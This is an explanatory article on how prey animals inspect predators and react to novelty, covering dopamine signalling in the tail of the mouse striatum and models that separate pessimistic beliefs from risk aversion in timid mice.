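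The experiments differed in ways that could explain this. Blue acaras live alongside guppies in Trinidad and may have learned or evolved to leave alert ones alone, whereas the smallmouth bass is a North American fish. Dugatkin's guppies also spent days in a tank they could not leave, so the bold fish may have died because of their general habits rather than the inspections themselves. Godin and Davis's result could also be explained by guppies choosing to approach predators that already look uninterested.

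The survival test in Smith and Blumstein's 2010 experiment suggests that the individual predator also matters. They put their guppies, six at a time, in a tank with one of three blue acaras for up to five days. Overall, each extra point on a fish's combined score for activity, boldness and exploration cut its risk of being eaten by about 12 percent. The reduction was 22 percent with one acara and about 2 percent with another, and there was no detectable effect with the third. Boldness by itself had nearly the same estimated benefit as activity but fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

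How close a fish goes to a predator can also depend on what its companion does. In a 1987 experiment, Manfred Milinski put a single stickleback in a tank with a mirror and a view of a live predatory fish. A mirror placed alongside the tank made the reflection seem to swim towards the predator with the stickleback, while an angled mirror made it seem to fall behind and turn away. Sticklebacks went closer to the predator when the reflection seemed to keep up.

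Milinski interpreted this as "tit for tat", a strategy of cooperating with a partner as long as the partner cooperates. But the stickleback may have felt safer with another fish nearby, or tried to stay close to its reflection. The fish would behave the same way in each case, so the mirror experiment does not show that it was tracking whether its partner cooperated.

Cooperation is still a puzzle because fish that stay behind can benefit from an inspection without facing the danger. This suggests that each fish in a large shoal should leave inspection to others. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* reports the opposite. Inspection may be safer in larger groups, which could outweigh the temptation to stay behind.

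### Gazelles that follow cheetahs

Thomson's gazelles inspect predators for much longer than fish do. *The costs and benefits of predator inspection behaviour in Thomson's gazelles* (FitzGibbon, 1994) reports that in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park, 52 percent of the groups that noticed a cheetah approached and followed it, for an average of 14 minutes and sometimes for more than an hour. Gazelles approached more readily in larger groups and in low vegetation, where the cheetah had less chance of ambushing them.

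FitzGibbon estimated the risk by dividing deaths by individual approaches. Groups of gazelles followed cheetahs in 90 cases, with an average of 65 gazelles per group, 73 percent of them adults. One adult died in about 4,271 adult approaches (90 × 65 × 0.73).

| Age and behaviour | Encounters | Deaths | FitzGibbon's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults that approached | 4,271 | 1 | 1 in 5,000, after rounding |
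| Adults that only watched | 8,926 | 0 | Less than 1 in 8,926 |
| Half-grown and adolescent gazelles that approached | 819 | 2 | 1 in 417, after rounding |
| Half-grown and adolescent gazelles that only watched | 949 | 0 | Less than 1 in 949 |

FitzGibbon concluded that approaching is more dangerous than watching, but the estimates depend on only three deaths. If the two were equally dangerous, there would still be about a 7 percent chance that all three deaths would be among the gazelles that approached. The gazelles' preference for approaching in safer conditions is further evidence that inspection is risky. Inspection also takes time, up to an estimated 4.2 percent of the day when inspections of lions are included.

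### Learning, deterring or showing off

Prey could benefit from inspecting a predator in several ways, and each explanation leads to a different prediction. If prey are gathering information, they should act on what they find. If they are deterring the predator, the predator should give up or move away. If males are displaying to mates, they should gain by being seen, and animals too young to breed should have little reason to take part.

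FitzGibbon's evidence favours the view that gazelles deter cheetahs by inspecting them. Cheetahs walked an average of 483 metres between rests when gazelles followed them and 199 metres when none did. After a failed hunt, they travelled 1.86 kilometres before trying again if gazelles had inspected them, compared with 0.85 kilometres otherwise. Cheetahs also rely on surprise. Within ten minutes of the first gazelle noticing a cheetah, 99 percent of gazelles within a kilometre had noticed it if a group followed it, compared with 83 percent if gazelles only stared.

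The predators that gazelles approach also fit this explanation. Gazelle groups approached lions, which also stalk their prey, 39 percent of the times they noticed them. They approached wild dogs only 3 percent of the time and never approached spotted hyenas. Wild dogs and hyenas run prey down in the open, so showing them they have been seen would achieve less. Approaching them may also be more dangerous.

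The gazelles did not seem to be checking whether a cheetah was about to hunt. They followed thin cheetahs for no longer than well-fed ones, and 14 minutes is much longer than they would need to look at a cheetah's belly. In groups that split, about 63 percent of the immature gazelles approached, compared with 50 percent of adults. The younger gazelles may have been learning about predators, but they could also have been worse at judging the danger.

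Male guppies may approach predators partly as a display to mates, though this cannot explain why half-grown gazelles do so. In 1996 Godin and Dugatkin reported that female guppies preferred males that approached a predator boldly, whatever the males' colouring. A male may therefore gain from inspecting a predator even if he learns nothing and the predator does not leave. Display need not have been the original purpose of inspection, however. Females could prefer bold males because only healthy ones can take the risk, in which case inspection must already have been risky for some other reason.

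### When it pays to fear everything new

Inspection helps prey learn about a particular predator, but an animal may not survive long enough to learn about each one. Prey that live in danger can instead become wary of new things in general. *Living in a risky world* describes experiments in which Grant Brown and colleagues exposed fish and amphibian larvae several times a day to chemicals from injured members of their own species. After four days, these animals showed a fright response to any new chemical, while animals that had lived in low-risk conditions did not.

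The signs of injury showed the animals that something nearby was killing animals like them. This makes any unknown smell more likely to belong to a predator, even though the signs gave no information about the new smell itself. The response may not be limited to smells. Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, found that such exposure also made zebrafish behave more anxiously, so some of this neophobia could be part of a more general fearfulness.

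A simple rule shows when the response is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a new cue signals danger, *d* the loss that reacting prevents when it does, and *c* the cost of reacting, such as missed food or courtship. Reacting to every new cue pays if

*p* × *d* > *c*

If *d* is 100 and *c* is 1, an animal should react when more than one new cue in a hundred signals danger. In a risky pond where *p* is 0.05, each reaction saves 5 units on average and loses 1. In a safe pond where *p* is 0.002, each reaction saves only 0.2, so the wary animal loses food for little protection.

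Some evidence suggests that wariness acquired in this way improves survival. Dorfman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fish exposed to signs of predators early in life in captivity later survived better in the wild. *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators* reports a benefit from exposure even before hatching. Neophobia may not be the cause of the better survival, since the same exposure can also make animals more vigilant or less active.

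Wild fish from places with predators are also more cautious. Rasmussen and Belk (2017), in *Predation environment affects boldness temperament of neotropical livebearers*, put 633 small Central American fish one at a time in an unfamiliar swim chamber. Among fish 48 millimetres long, those from sites without predators were 4.9 times as likely to swim about as those from sites with predators. These more cautious fish may have learned caution from experience, but they may also have inherited it, or predators may have already eaten the bolder fish.

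General wariness is most useful where predators are varied or keep changing, because prey then often meet one they have had no chance to learn about. If all the danger comes from a single kind of predator, an animal that has learned its smell can avoid it and treat unfamiliar smells as harmless. In that case *p* is low for an unfamiliar smell even though the pond is dangerous, and fearing everything new would mostly make the animal miss food.

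## Dopamine and the prediction of threat from new objects

An animal often has to decide whether to approach a new object before learning whether it is dangerous. In mice, the decision depends partly on dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the tail of the striatum. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, and the tail is its rearmost part.

Dopamine is better known for its role in learning about rewards. If a thirsty mouse gets more water than it expected, dopamine rises in much of the striatum, and this prediction error makes the mouse more likely to repeat what it just did. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to other things. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017) reports that new cues raised dopamine in the tail immediately, but had no effect on it in the ventral striatum, a region central to reward learning, until the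 researchers had paired them with reward.

Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, recorded dopamine at one site in each of 66 mice while giving them drops of water and playing tones. Water raised dopamine across much of the striatum. Louder tones produced larger responses only in the tail, and smaller responses towards the front. The division is imperfect, because dopamine in one part of the ventral striatum rises with both rewards and unpleasant events, according to the review *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning*.

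### The first retreat and later avoidance

Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018) found in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* that the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum grew with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but did not reflect the value of a reward. When they killed the neurons that supply the tail with dopamine, mice still retreated normally at first from new or intense stimuli but avoided them less afterwards. The neurons therefore seemed to reinforce avoidance rather than trigger the first retreat.

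The researchers also used optogenetics to activate the dopamine fibres with light. In a choice task, mice avoided the option that triggered the stimulation. Stimulation also partly restored their avoidance of an object they had got used to.

The signal responds to only some unpleasant events. Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018) note in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling* that it rose when mice felt a puff of air or heard a loud tone, but hardly changed when they tasted something bitter or missed an expected reward. A puff of air could come from an attacker, while a missing reward is only disappointing. Siciliano and colleagues suggest that dopamine carries information on at least two scales, one for value and one for threat.

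### Nose first, tail behind

Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) studied in more detail what mice do near a new object in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*. They let 26 mice explore an empty arena 60 cm square for two days. Then they put an object, usually made of toy building blocks, near one corner for 25 minutes a day and used software to track each mouse's nose and tail. In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached nose first with its tail behind it. The researchers call this cautious inspection "risk assessment".

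After that the mice diverged. Some began to expose their tails to the object, which the researchers call engagement, while others never did. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated with the time it spent there on the second day (0.87) and the fourth (0.66). It did not correlate significantly with the time the mouse had spent in that spot when it was empty, so a liking for the spot does not explain why the mice differed.

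In the arena, nine other mice found an object they already knew from their home cages. They also began with their tails behind them, but soon exposed their tails. This separates the effects of surprise and novelty. A known object in an unexpected place made mice cautious at first, but only a new object delayed engagement for long.

The researchers recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum in 15 mice. Dopamine rose around the time a mouse was closest to the object and began to retreat. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. This was still true when the researchers compared the same number of approaches from each mouse, so it was not simply because bolder mice had visited more and got used to the object.

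Dopamine responses tend to shrink with repeated visits, while engagement becomes more common. When the researchers controlled for the number of visits, the size of a response was no longer linked to the mouse's posture on that approach, but it was still linked to its posture on the next. This fits better with a signal that changes what the mouse has learned than with one that makes it turn back immediately.

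Mice still assessed risk after their dopamine neurons were killed. All 17 began with cautious approaches, but they went on to expose their tails more often than 17 mice with intact neurons (*p* = 0.010).

### How a harmless object can come to be avoided

Akiti and colleagues' model gives a new object an initial threat estimate instead of an exploration bonus, before the mouse has any evidence of harm. Each visit then produces prediction errors that revise the estimate.

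In the first model, the object itself was a constant threat. The predicted threat only grew, so every mouse should have ended up avoiding the object. A model in which mice start with an estimate of the threat that experience can correct also allows for some mice to engage with the object.

A simplified version has two estimates, one for being at the object and one for being nearby, where the mouse decides whether to go on. On each visit, the mouse first revises the nearby estimate:

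new nearby estimate = old nearby estimate + 0.2 × (estimate at the object − old nearby estimate)

It then finds that nothing bad happens at the object:

new estimate at the object = old estimate at the object + 0.2 × (0 − old estimate at the object)

Suppose a wary mouse starts with a threat estimate of 1 at the object and a calm mouse starts with 0.6. Both start with an estimate of 0 nearby, and a mouse stays away once its nearby estimate exceeds 0.3. The table shows what happens if both keep visiting.

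| Visits completed | Wary mouse, at the object | Wary mouse, nearby | Calm mouse, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The nearby estimate rises at first because the mouse learns that approaching leads to something it considers threatening. It falls later as the mouse learns that the object does no harm. The calm mouse's estimate never reaches 0.3, so the mouse keeps visiting and its fear fades. The wary mouse's estimate passes 0.3 after two visits, and the mouse then stays away. Its estimate would be back below 0.3 after ten visits if it kept visiting, but by staying away it learns nothing more and goes on avoiding a harmless object.

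The full model also includes uncertainty. A mouse keeps its tail behind it while it cannot tell whether the threat is above or below its limit, and it engages or stays away only when it is fairly sure. The variance of its threat estimate falls from 1 on the first visit to 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. If the wary mouse in the example stayed unsure long enough to make ten cautious visits, it would get past the peak and discover that the object is safe.

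In older theories, fear of a new thing is strongest at the start and fades. In Akiti and colleagues' account, it builds up over the first few visits, which would explain why some mice inspect an object several times before they begin to avoid it. They also suggest that the initial estimate of threat depends on physical salience, such as how bright, loud or large the object is. A neophobic mouse might therefore be unusually sensitive to strong stimuli rather than better at noticing what is new. Their experiment could not test this because nearly all the mice met the same kind of object.

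The simulations show that the model can produce the observed types of behaviour, but they don't show that mice learn this way. The researchers set the learning rate and other values in advance instead of estimating them from each mouse. The simulated mice also kept visiting the object whatever their estimates were, so the researchers inferred permanent avoidance from the model rather than simulating it. Shen et al. later fitted a different model, with pessimistic beliefs and risk aversion, to the same mice.

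### Water beside a monster

The mice in the arena lost nothing by keeping away from the toy blocks. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues set up a task in which mice that avoided a threat would miss out on water. Thirsty mice left a shelter to get a drop of water 40 cm from the door. At the far end of the arena stood a dinosaur mask, which the researchers called a monster. When a mouse came within 10 cm of the water, the monster lunged back and forth with a loud roar until the mouse returned to the shelter. The monster never hurt the mice.

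All 24 mice set off the monster on their first trial, and most fled without drinking. On later trials that day, they increasingly turned back before the monster moved. Over three sessions they got better at reaching the water, but they still hurried back to the shelter. They seem to have learned to drink while still regarding the monster as a threat.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but not when the mice drank. Mice with larger responses avoided the monster more (correlation of 0.69 across 19 mice). A big monster also produced a larger dopamine response and more avoidance than a small one, which supports the idea that physical salience sets the threat estimate. However, the dopamine comparison included only three mice for each size.

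Mice without the dopamine neurons reached the water from the first trial with the monster. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that mice still retreat from the first puff of air after the neurons are killed. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that a puff hits the eye, so a mouse can recoil without estimating any danger, whereas a monster that never touches the mouse is only a potential threat. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing both results.

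Dopamine acts on two main kinds of neuron in the striatum, one with D1 receptors and the other with D2 receptors. Killing the D1 neurons in the tail of the striatum greatly reduced avoidance from the first day. Killing the D2 neurons there made no clear difference on the first day, but unlike normal mice, those mice did not get better at reaching the water on later days. D1 neurons therefore promote avoidance, and D2 neurons help a mouse overcome it.

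In mice without the dopamine neurons, a drug that activates D1 receptors and a drug that activates D2 receptors each restored avoidance. The receptors themselves therefore do not have opposite effects on avoidance. This makes sense if dopamine strengthens the D1 neurons and restrains the D2 neurons, because both changes favour avoidance.

The tail of the striatum does not control avoidance alone. In the preprint *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a similar test and found that killing the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum also impaired avoidance of the monster. The mice became worse at pursuing distant rewards too, an effect that Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues did not find when they damaged the tail's dopamine supply.

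In recordings, dopamine in the ventral striatum followed how fast a mouse was moving towards its current goal, either the water or the shelter. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum depended on how near the monster was and which way the mouse was facing relative to it. A fleeing mouse may need both signals, since it has to notice the monster and reach the shelter.

### Hungry mice explore more

*Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling in the tail* (Kamath, Lodder and colleagues, 2025) studied how hunger affects exploration with a toy block and no food, which avoids the confound in tests that place food beside the object. Hungry mice did not approach the block significantly more often than well-fed mice, but they stayed longer and exposed their tails for more of that time.

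Hungry mice also had a smaller average dopamine response in the tail of the striatum than well-fed mice. The two groups' responses were similar on the first several visits, but faded faster in the hungry mice. In terms of the learning model, hunger seems to help mice learn faster that an object is harmless, more than it lowers their initial threat estimate.

The researchers traced the effect to AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates appetite. These neurons are active during hunger. Activating them in well-fed mice made the mice eat more, explore the block more and release less dopamine in the tail of the striatum. Inhibiting them in hungry mice reduced exploration and increased the dopamine response.

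To test whether the drop in dopamine caused the extra exploration, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum whenever a hungry mouse came near the block. These mice spent less time with the block than hungry mice that received the light without the dopamine release. They ate just as much afterwards, so the stimulation had not removed their hunger.

### What recordings, lesions and stimulation can establish

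Recordings show when dopamine rises and which mice have the largest responses, but not whether dopamine causes avoidance. A mouse that is frightened for some other reason might both release more dopamine and stay away from the object.

Lesions show that the neurons are needed for normal avoidance. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that avoidance fell more when the damage was farther back in the striatum (a correlation of 0.83 with position), so damage to the striatum in general cannot explain the effect. The dopamine neurons may also release another messenger, glutamate, but when the researchers disabled a gene the neurons need to release it, the mice avoided the monster as much as before, which points to dopamine. Because lesions are permanent, they cannot show whether dopamine matters during a retreat or only in learning from it.

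In another experiment, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues stimulated dopamine release while mice saw a light and heard a sound. The D1 neurons immediately responded more strongly, and their response had not faded by the next session, whereas it had in other mice. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum can therefore have both an immediate and a lasting effect.

It is less clear whether the stimulation itself is unpleasant. Menegas and colleagues' mice avoided it, but Kamath and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which mice that could choose where to spend their time did not. They point out that the earlier researchers had not matched the dopamine release to a natural response, so differences in stimulation strength might explain the disagreement. Kamath and colleagues matched their own stimulation to the dopamine that a foot shock releases, so their experiment is better evidence that natural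 amounts of dopamine in the tail can reduce exploration of a new object.

Much of this evidence comes from one group, since Naoshige Uchida and Mitsuko Watabe-Uchida of Harvard worked on all the main experiments, but other laboratories have found related effects. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) reported that dopamine neurons supplying the tail carry a prediction error for unpleasant events and that mice need these neurons while learning to fear a cue. *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons* cites work in which inhibiting dopamine fibres in the tail reduced fear responses to sounds.

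### Threat or salience

Loud tones and large objects raise dopamine in the tail even when they do no harm, so the signal might represent salience (how much something stands out) rather than threat. Akiti and colleagues built a second model on this idea, in which moderate salience makes a mouse inspect an object and high salience makes it stay away, much as Halliday and Lester had proposed for fear. This model reproduced the same range of behaviour as the threat model, so the two can't be told apart by observing normal mice.

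The lesion results slightly favour the view that the dopamine signal predicts threat over the view that it marks salience. If salience drove inspection, mice without the signal should have skipped risk assessment and engaged at once, but all of them began cautiously. However, some neurons may have survived, and a finer analysis of the mice's movements found fewer cautious approaches after the lesions. The stimulation experiments give stronger evidence, because a signal that only drew attention to an object would not obviously make a hungry mouse spend less time with it.

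A third interpretation is that the signal reflects movement. The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits* describes an experiment in which dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the striatum responded to movement and seemed to reinforce actions that mice often repeated. A retreat is a movement, so this could account for part of the signal near a new object. Movement cannot easily explain why dopamine rose more with louder tones in mice with their heads fixed in place, or why it rose when a monster charged but not when a mouse drank.

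The signal also depends on what a mouse learns about a cue. Akiti and colleagues describe earlier work in which the tail's response to a new cue faded if nothing followed the cue, and faded more slowly if the cue predicted some outcome, especially a threatening one. "Threat" therefore seems the better description of what the signal comes to predict, while salience helps determine its initial size.

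One result from Kamath and colleagues does not fit this interpretation well. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also rose when mice picked up and ate chocolate pellets, which they had already encountered the day before. The response did not shrink as the mice ate more pellets, although every pellet was harmless.

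## Pessimistic beliefs and aversion to risk

In Akiti and colleagues' model, mice differ in how much threat they expect from a new object. Two mice that expect the same threat could still behave differently if one gives more weight to the worst that could happen. Similarly, one person may refuse to fly because they think planes often crash, while another knows how rare crashes are and refuses anyway.

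### What an animal expects

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe a belief about a probability. An animal with the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) behaves as if it had already made *a* harmful visits and *b* harmless ones, so it puts the chance of harm at *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each further harmless visit adds 1 to *b*.

The priors Beta(1, 4) and Beta(20, 80) both give a 0.2 chance of harm. After ten harmless visits, the estimate falls to 1/15, or about 0.07, under Beta(1, 4), but only to 20/110, or about 0.18, under Beta(20, 80). Animals with these priors would be equally wary of an object at first, but only the one with the more flexible prior, Beta(1, 4), would soon relax.

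### How much the worst cases count

Suppose an animal that approaches an object has a 5 percent chance of losing 10 units and a 95 percent chance of gaining 1. The average result is a gain of 0.45 units, so an animal that cares only about the average should approach.

A risk-averse animal gives the loss more weight than its probability warrants. One way to express this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. If α is 0.1, the worst tenth of cases consists of the 5 percent that end in harm and another 5 percent that bring a gain of 1, so the average is −4.5 and the animal should stay away. If α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. In this example, an animal should approach only if its α is above 0.55.

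Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, explain that CVaR is also an ordinary average taken after the probabilities of bad outcomes are multiplied by up to 1/α. Here, the chance of harm rises from 5 to 50 percent. An animal that is indifferent to risk but believes the chance of harm is 50 percent also values the approach at −4.5, so a single refusal can't show whether an animal is averse to risk or pessimistic about the chance of harm.

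### A model with both kinds of caution

In *Risking your Tail*, Shen and Dayan (2025) built a model in which a mouse can be cautious because it has pessimistic beliefs or because it is averse to risk. They fitted the model to data from the 26 mice that Akiti and colleagues had watched near an unfamiliar object. The paper by Shen et al. is the final version of the same work.

A mouse in the model is either at the object or at a "nest", which stands for everywhere else in the arena. It can approach the object cautiously, with its tail behind it, or confidently, with its tail exposed. A visit lasts two, three or four turns. The mouse imagines that a predator might detect it during the visit, although the real arena contained no predator. A confident approach gives the mouse more information about the object but makes escape less likely if the predator comes.

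The chance of detection rises the longer the mouse stays, as if the predator were gradually noticing it:

chance on this turn = chance on the last turn + (1 − chance on the last turn) × extra danger of this turn

The chance drops back when the mouse returns to the nest, so it has reason to make several short visits rather than one long one. Suppose the first turn is safe and the mouse expects an extra danger of 0.2 on each later turn. The table shows how ten harmless two-turn visits change its beliefs, depending on its prior for the second turn.

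| Turn | Chance of detection before any visit | After ten visits, flexible prior Beta(1, 4) | After ten visits, firm prior Beta(20, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Short visits make longer ones look safer too, even though the mouse has never stayed for a third turn. A mouse with a flexible belief therefore tends to lengthen its visits.

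An exploration bonus draws the mouse to the object. The bonus shrinks while the mouse is at the object, faster during a confident approach, and slowly grows back as the mouse forgets what it learned or begins to suspect that the object has changed. The mouse sets out when the bonus exceeds the harm it expects from the danger.

CVaR enters into that cost. The model applies it at every step of a plan rather than once to the final outcome, which can compound the caution. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) give an example in which an agent with an α of 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. But applying CVaR at every step does not always make an agent more cautious. In *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) simulated a game in which each pump earns money but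 may burst the balloon. An agent that committed to a level of risk at the start stopped pumping sooner than one that reapplied the same α at each pump. The same α can therefore mean different amounts of caution in different models.

### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

Shen and Dayan first grouped the mice by their behavior. Twelve "brave" mice switched from cautious to confident approaches and later spent less time at the object. Five "intermediate" mice also switched, but their time at the object did not decline. Nine "timid" mice never approached confidently, though they kept returning to the object.

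| Group | Expected danger on the second turn | Expected danger on later turns | Response to harmless visits | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | 0.22 | Low | Beliefs change quickly | High |
| Intermediate | 0.26 | Between the other groups | Mostly flexible beliefs | Between the other groups |
| Timid | 0.28 | High | Beliefs change slowly | Low |

The groups barely differed in how dangerous they expected a brief visit to be, but they differed more in their expectations for a long visit and in how readily they changed their minds. According to the fits, the timid mice were also more averse to risk.

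The bonus also explains how often brave mice visited. Those with a larger initial bonus kept visiting often for longer before slowing down. After that, how soon they returned depended on how fast the bonus refilled.

Shen and Dayan also fitted their model to the behavior of the nine mice that met an object they already knew from their home cages. Eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. Compared with 11 brave mice from the main experiment, the nine expected less danger, were surer of that belief and had a smaller exploration bonus. This makes sense because a familiar object is less threatening and leaves less to discover.

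In the fits, these nine mice were also less risk-averse than the brave ones, which is harder to explain. If risk aversion is a lasting trait, familiarity with the object should not change it. The comparison group contained only brave mice, so it should already have been less risk-averse than average. Some of the estimated difference in risk aversion may really be a difference in belief.

### How timid mice censor their own evidence

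In the model, a timid mouse never has a bad experience at the object and becomes slightly less afraid with each visit, but its curiosity runs out before its fear does. For example, a mouse's expected penalty might be ten times the chance of harm, while its curiosity bonus starts at 3 and shrinks by a fifth with each visit.

| Harmless visits | Bonus | Expected cost, flexible prior Beta(1, 4) | Expected cost, firm prior Beta(20, 80) |
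|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.67 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.43 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The mouse with the firm prior stops after two visits, having learned almost nothing. The mouse with the flexible prior makes five visits and halves its estimate of the danger. Both then wait for the bonus to refill, but the first returns only when the bonus is nearly 2, while the second needs only 1. The mouse with the firm prior therefore collects evidence more slowly, even though it needs more of it. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. In their full model, timid mice also keep their visits short, so they never find out whether a long visit is safe.

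In Shen and Dayan's model, fear only falls, whereas in Akiti and colleagues' model it builds up at first. Shen and Dayan use the refilling bonus to explain why timid mice kept coming back, which the earlier model did not address. Their model also predicts that even the most timid mouse will eventually approach with its tail exposed, but the experiment was too short to test this.

Self-censoring can happen even with a reasonable prior and no aversion to risk. In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) imagine foxes that dig up burrows, each of which holds either a rabbit, a gain of 1 unit, or a badger, a loss of 1 unit. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one, and each fox correctly starts by thinking the two environments equally likely. The best strategy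 is to give up after meeting two more badgers than rabbits. Even in a good environment, a fox that follows this strategy has a (1/3)², or about 11 percent, chance of eventually giving up.

After 20 burrows, 11.1 percent of the foxes in the good environment wrongly thought it was probably bad, while only 0.2 percent of those in the bad environment made the opposite mistake. This is because a fox that is too optimistic keeps digging and soon discovers its error, while a fox that has given up learns nothing more. A more optimistic rule would stop some of the unlucky foxes from giving up, but foxes that followed it would do worse on average.

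The object never hurt any of the mice, so bad luck during the experiment cannot explain why some were timid. The timid mice could have acquired their firm priors through bad luck earlier in life, but the model takes those priors as given.

People can keep a false belief in a similar way. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. After 16 misleading draws made one bag seem better, people chose freely between the bags 84 times. When a quarter of the balls cost money and the rest did nothing, people still believed at the end that the bags differed, by 7 percentage points on average. When three quarters of the balls cost money, the false belief disappeared, probably because frequent losses led people to try both bags.

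In a separate experiment with gains instead of losses, no significant false belief remained. However, the average in the frequent-gains condition was still 4 points, and the researchers did not test whether this differed from 7. The evidence that false beliefs can survive free choice is therefore stronger than the evidence that losses preserve them more than gains do.

### What the fits cannot separate

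Shen and Dayan could not tell whether a timid mouse expected more danger or was more averse to risk. A fit with a high estimate of danger and little risk aversion matched a mouse's behaviour about as well as one with a lower estimate and more risk aversion. Rigter and colleagues help to explain why by proving that using CVaR is equivalent to taking an ordinary average after raising the probabilities of dangerous environments and of bad luck within each one. Risk aversion can therefore have much the same effect as a pessimistic prior.

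Shen and Dayan tested for this problem by simulating mice with known settings and trying to recover those settings from the simulated behaviour. They recovered the size of the bonus and its refill rate well. For α and the expected danger on the second turn, the average estimates were worse than guessing the same average value for every mouse. The firmness of the belief about the second turn was easier to recover. The claim that timid mice change their minds slowly is therefore better supported than the claim that they are risk-averse.

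Varying only the priors, with α set to 1 for every mouse, fitted the whole range of behaviour equally well. Varying only risk aversion, with the same prior for every mouse, did not. Some mice moved from cautious visits of two turns to confident visits of three turns and never stayed for a fourth. In the model, this requires a belief that the fourth turn is especially dangerous. Making a bold mouse more risk-averse only delays its switch to confident visits or, if the increase is large enough, prevents it.

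Risk aversion alone failed to fit the mice's behaviour, which is good evidence that mice need different beliefs within this model. Priors alone did fit it, but this is weaker evidence against risk aversion because the priors are so adjustable. The model gives each mouse six numbers for its beliefs about danger, plus α, the initial bonus and the refill rate. Shen and Dayan fitted these nine numbers to only four or five summary measures of each mouse's behaviour, such as the length of its visits and when it became confident. With so many adjustable numbers, a good fit doesn't show that mice have the beliefs in the model.

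Leaving risk aversion out of a model can also distort its other estimates. Gagne and Dayan analysed the choices of 792 people in a two-stage gambling task. When they allowed for risk aversion, many people who had seemed slow to learn, or prone to repeating their choices, turned out to be avoiding uncertain options. Similarly, a mouse that seems to have a firm belief when the model omits risk aversion might instead be risk-averse and learn at a normal speed.

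A reviewer of the first version of *Risking your Tail* said the model was only a hypothesis about the mice's internal states, because Akiti and colleagues' simple experiment allows many other explanations. Shen and Dayan replied that mice could produce the same behaviour from habit, without calculating probabilities. They also knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration to compare with theirs.

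The model also fails to reproduce some of the mice's behavior. Its visits can only get longer, whereas some real mice shortened theirs after their exploration peaked.

### Experiments that could separate them

Experience should correct a pessimistic belief, but it won't necessarily remove an aversion to risk. Shen and Dayan therefore suggest looking at behaviour after an animal has finished learning. They also point out that forced exposure would speed up this learning.

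The earlier gamble, with a loss of 10 or a gain of 1, shows what such an experiment would need. Suppose a pessimistic animal starts with the prior Beta(5, 5) and is indifferent to risk, while a risk-averse animal starts with Beta(5, 95) and has an α of 0.1. The table gives the value each animal places on another approach after visits controlled by an experimenter.

| Experience | Pessimist | Risk-averse animal |
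|---|---|---|
| None | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 200 visits, 10 of them harmful | 0.21 | −4.5 |
| 1,000 visits, none harmful | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If an object is occasionally dangerous, a pessimistic animal learns that the danger is rare and starts to approach, while a risk-averse animal keeps avoiding it. If the object is harmless, both eventually approach, because even ten times a tiny probability of danger is small. The object in Akiti and colleagues' experiment was harmless, so running the experiment for longer would be a poor way to distinguish pessimism from risk aversion. An occasional puff of air at the object would be a better test, provided the mice made enough visits to learn how often it came.

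Confinement near the object could itself frighten a mouse, as confinement in the open arms of the plus-maze frightened rats. An experimenter would need a comparison group confined for the same time near something familiar.

Shen and Dayan also propose testing each animal in a series of environments. A belief may concern only one kind of object or place, whereas risk aversion could affect every choice with an uncertain outcome. For example, researchers could train mice thoroughly on a choice between a small, certain drink and a larger one that sometimes comes with a puff of air. Once the mice knew the odds, their prior beliefs should matter little. If the mice that preferred the certain drink were also more timid near a new object, that would favour risk aversion as the explanation.

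A weak correlation would be harder to interpret, because risk aversion may depend on the situation. Shen and Dayan cite research on marmosets inspecting a stuffed predator, which found that some individuals' risk aversion changed with context.

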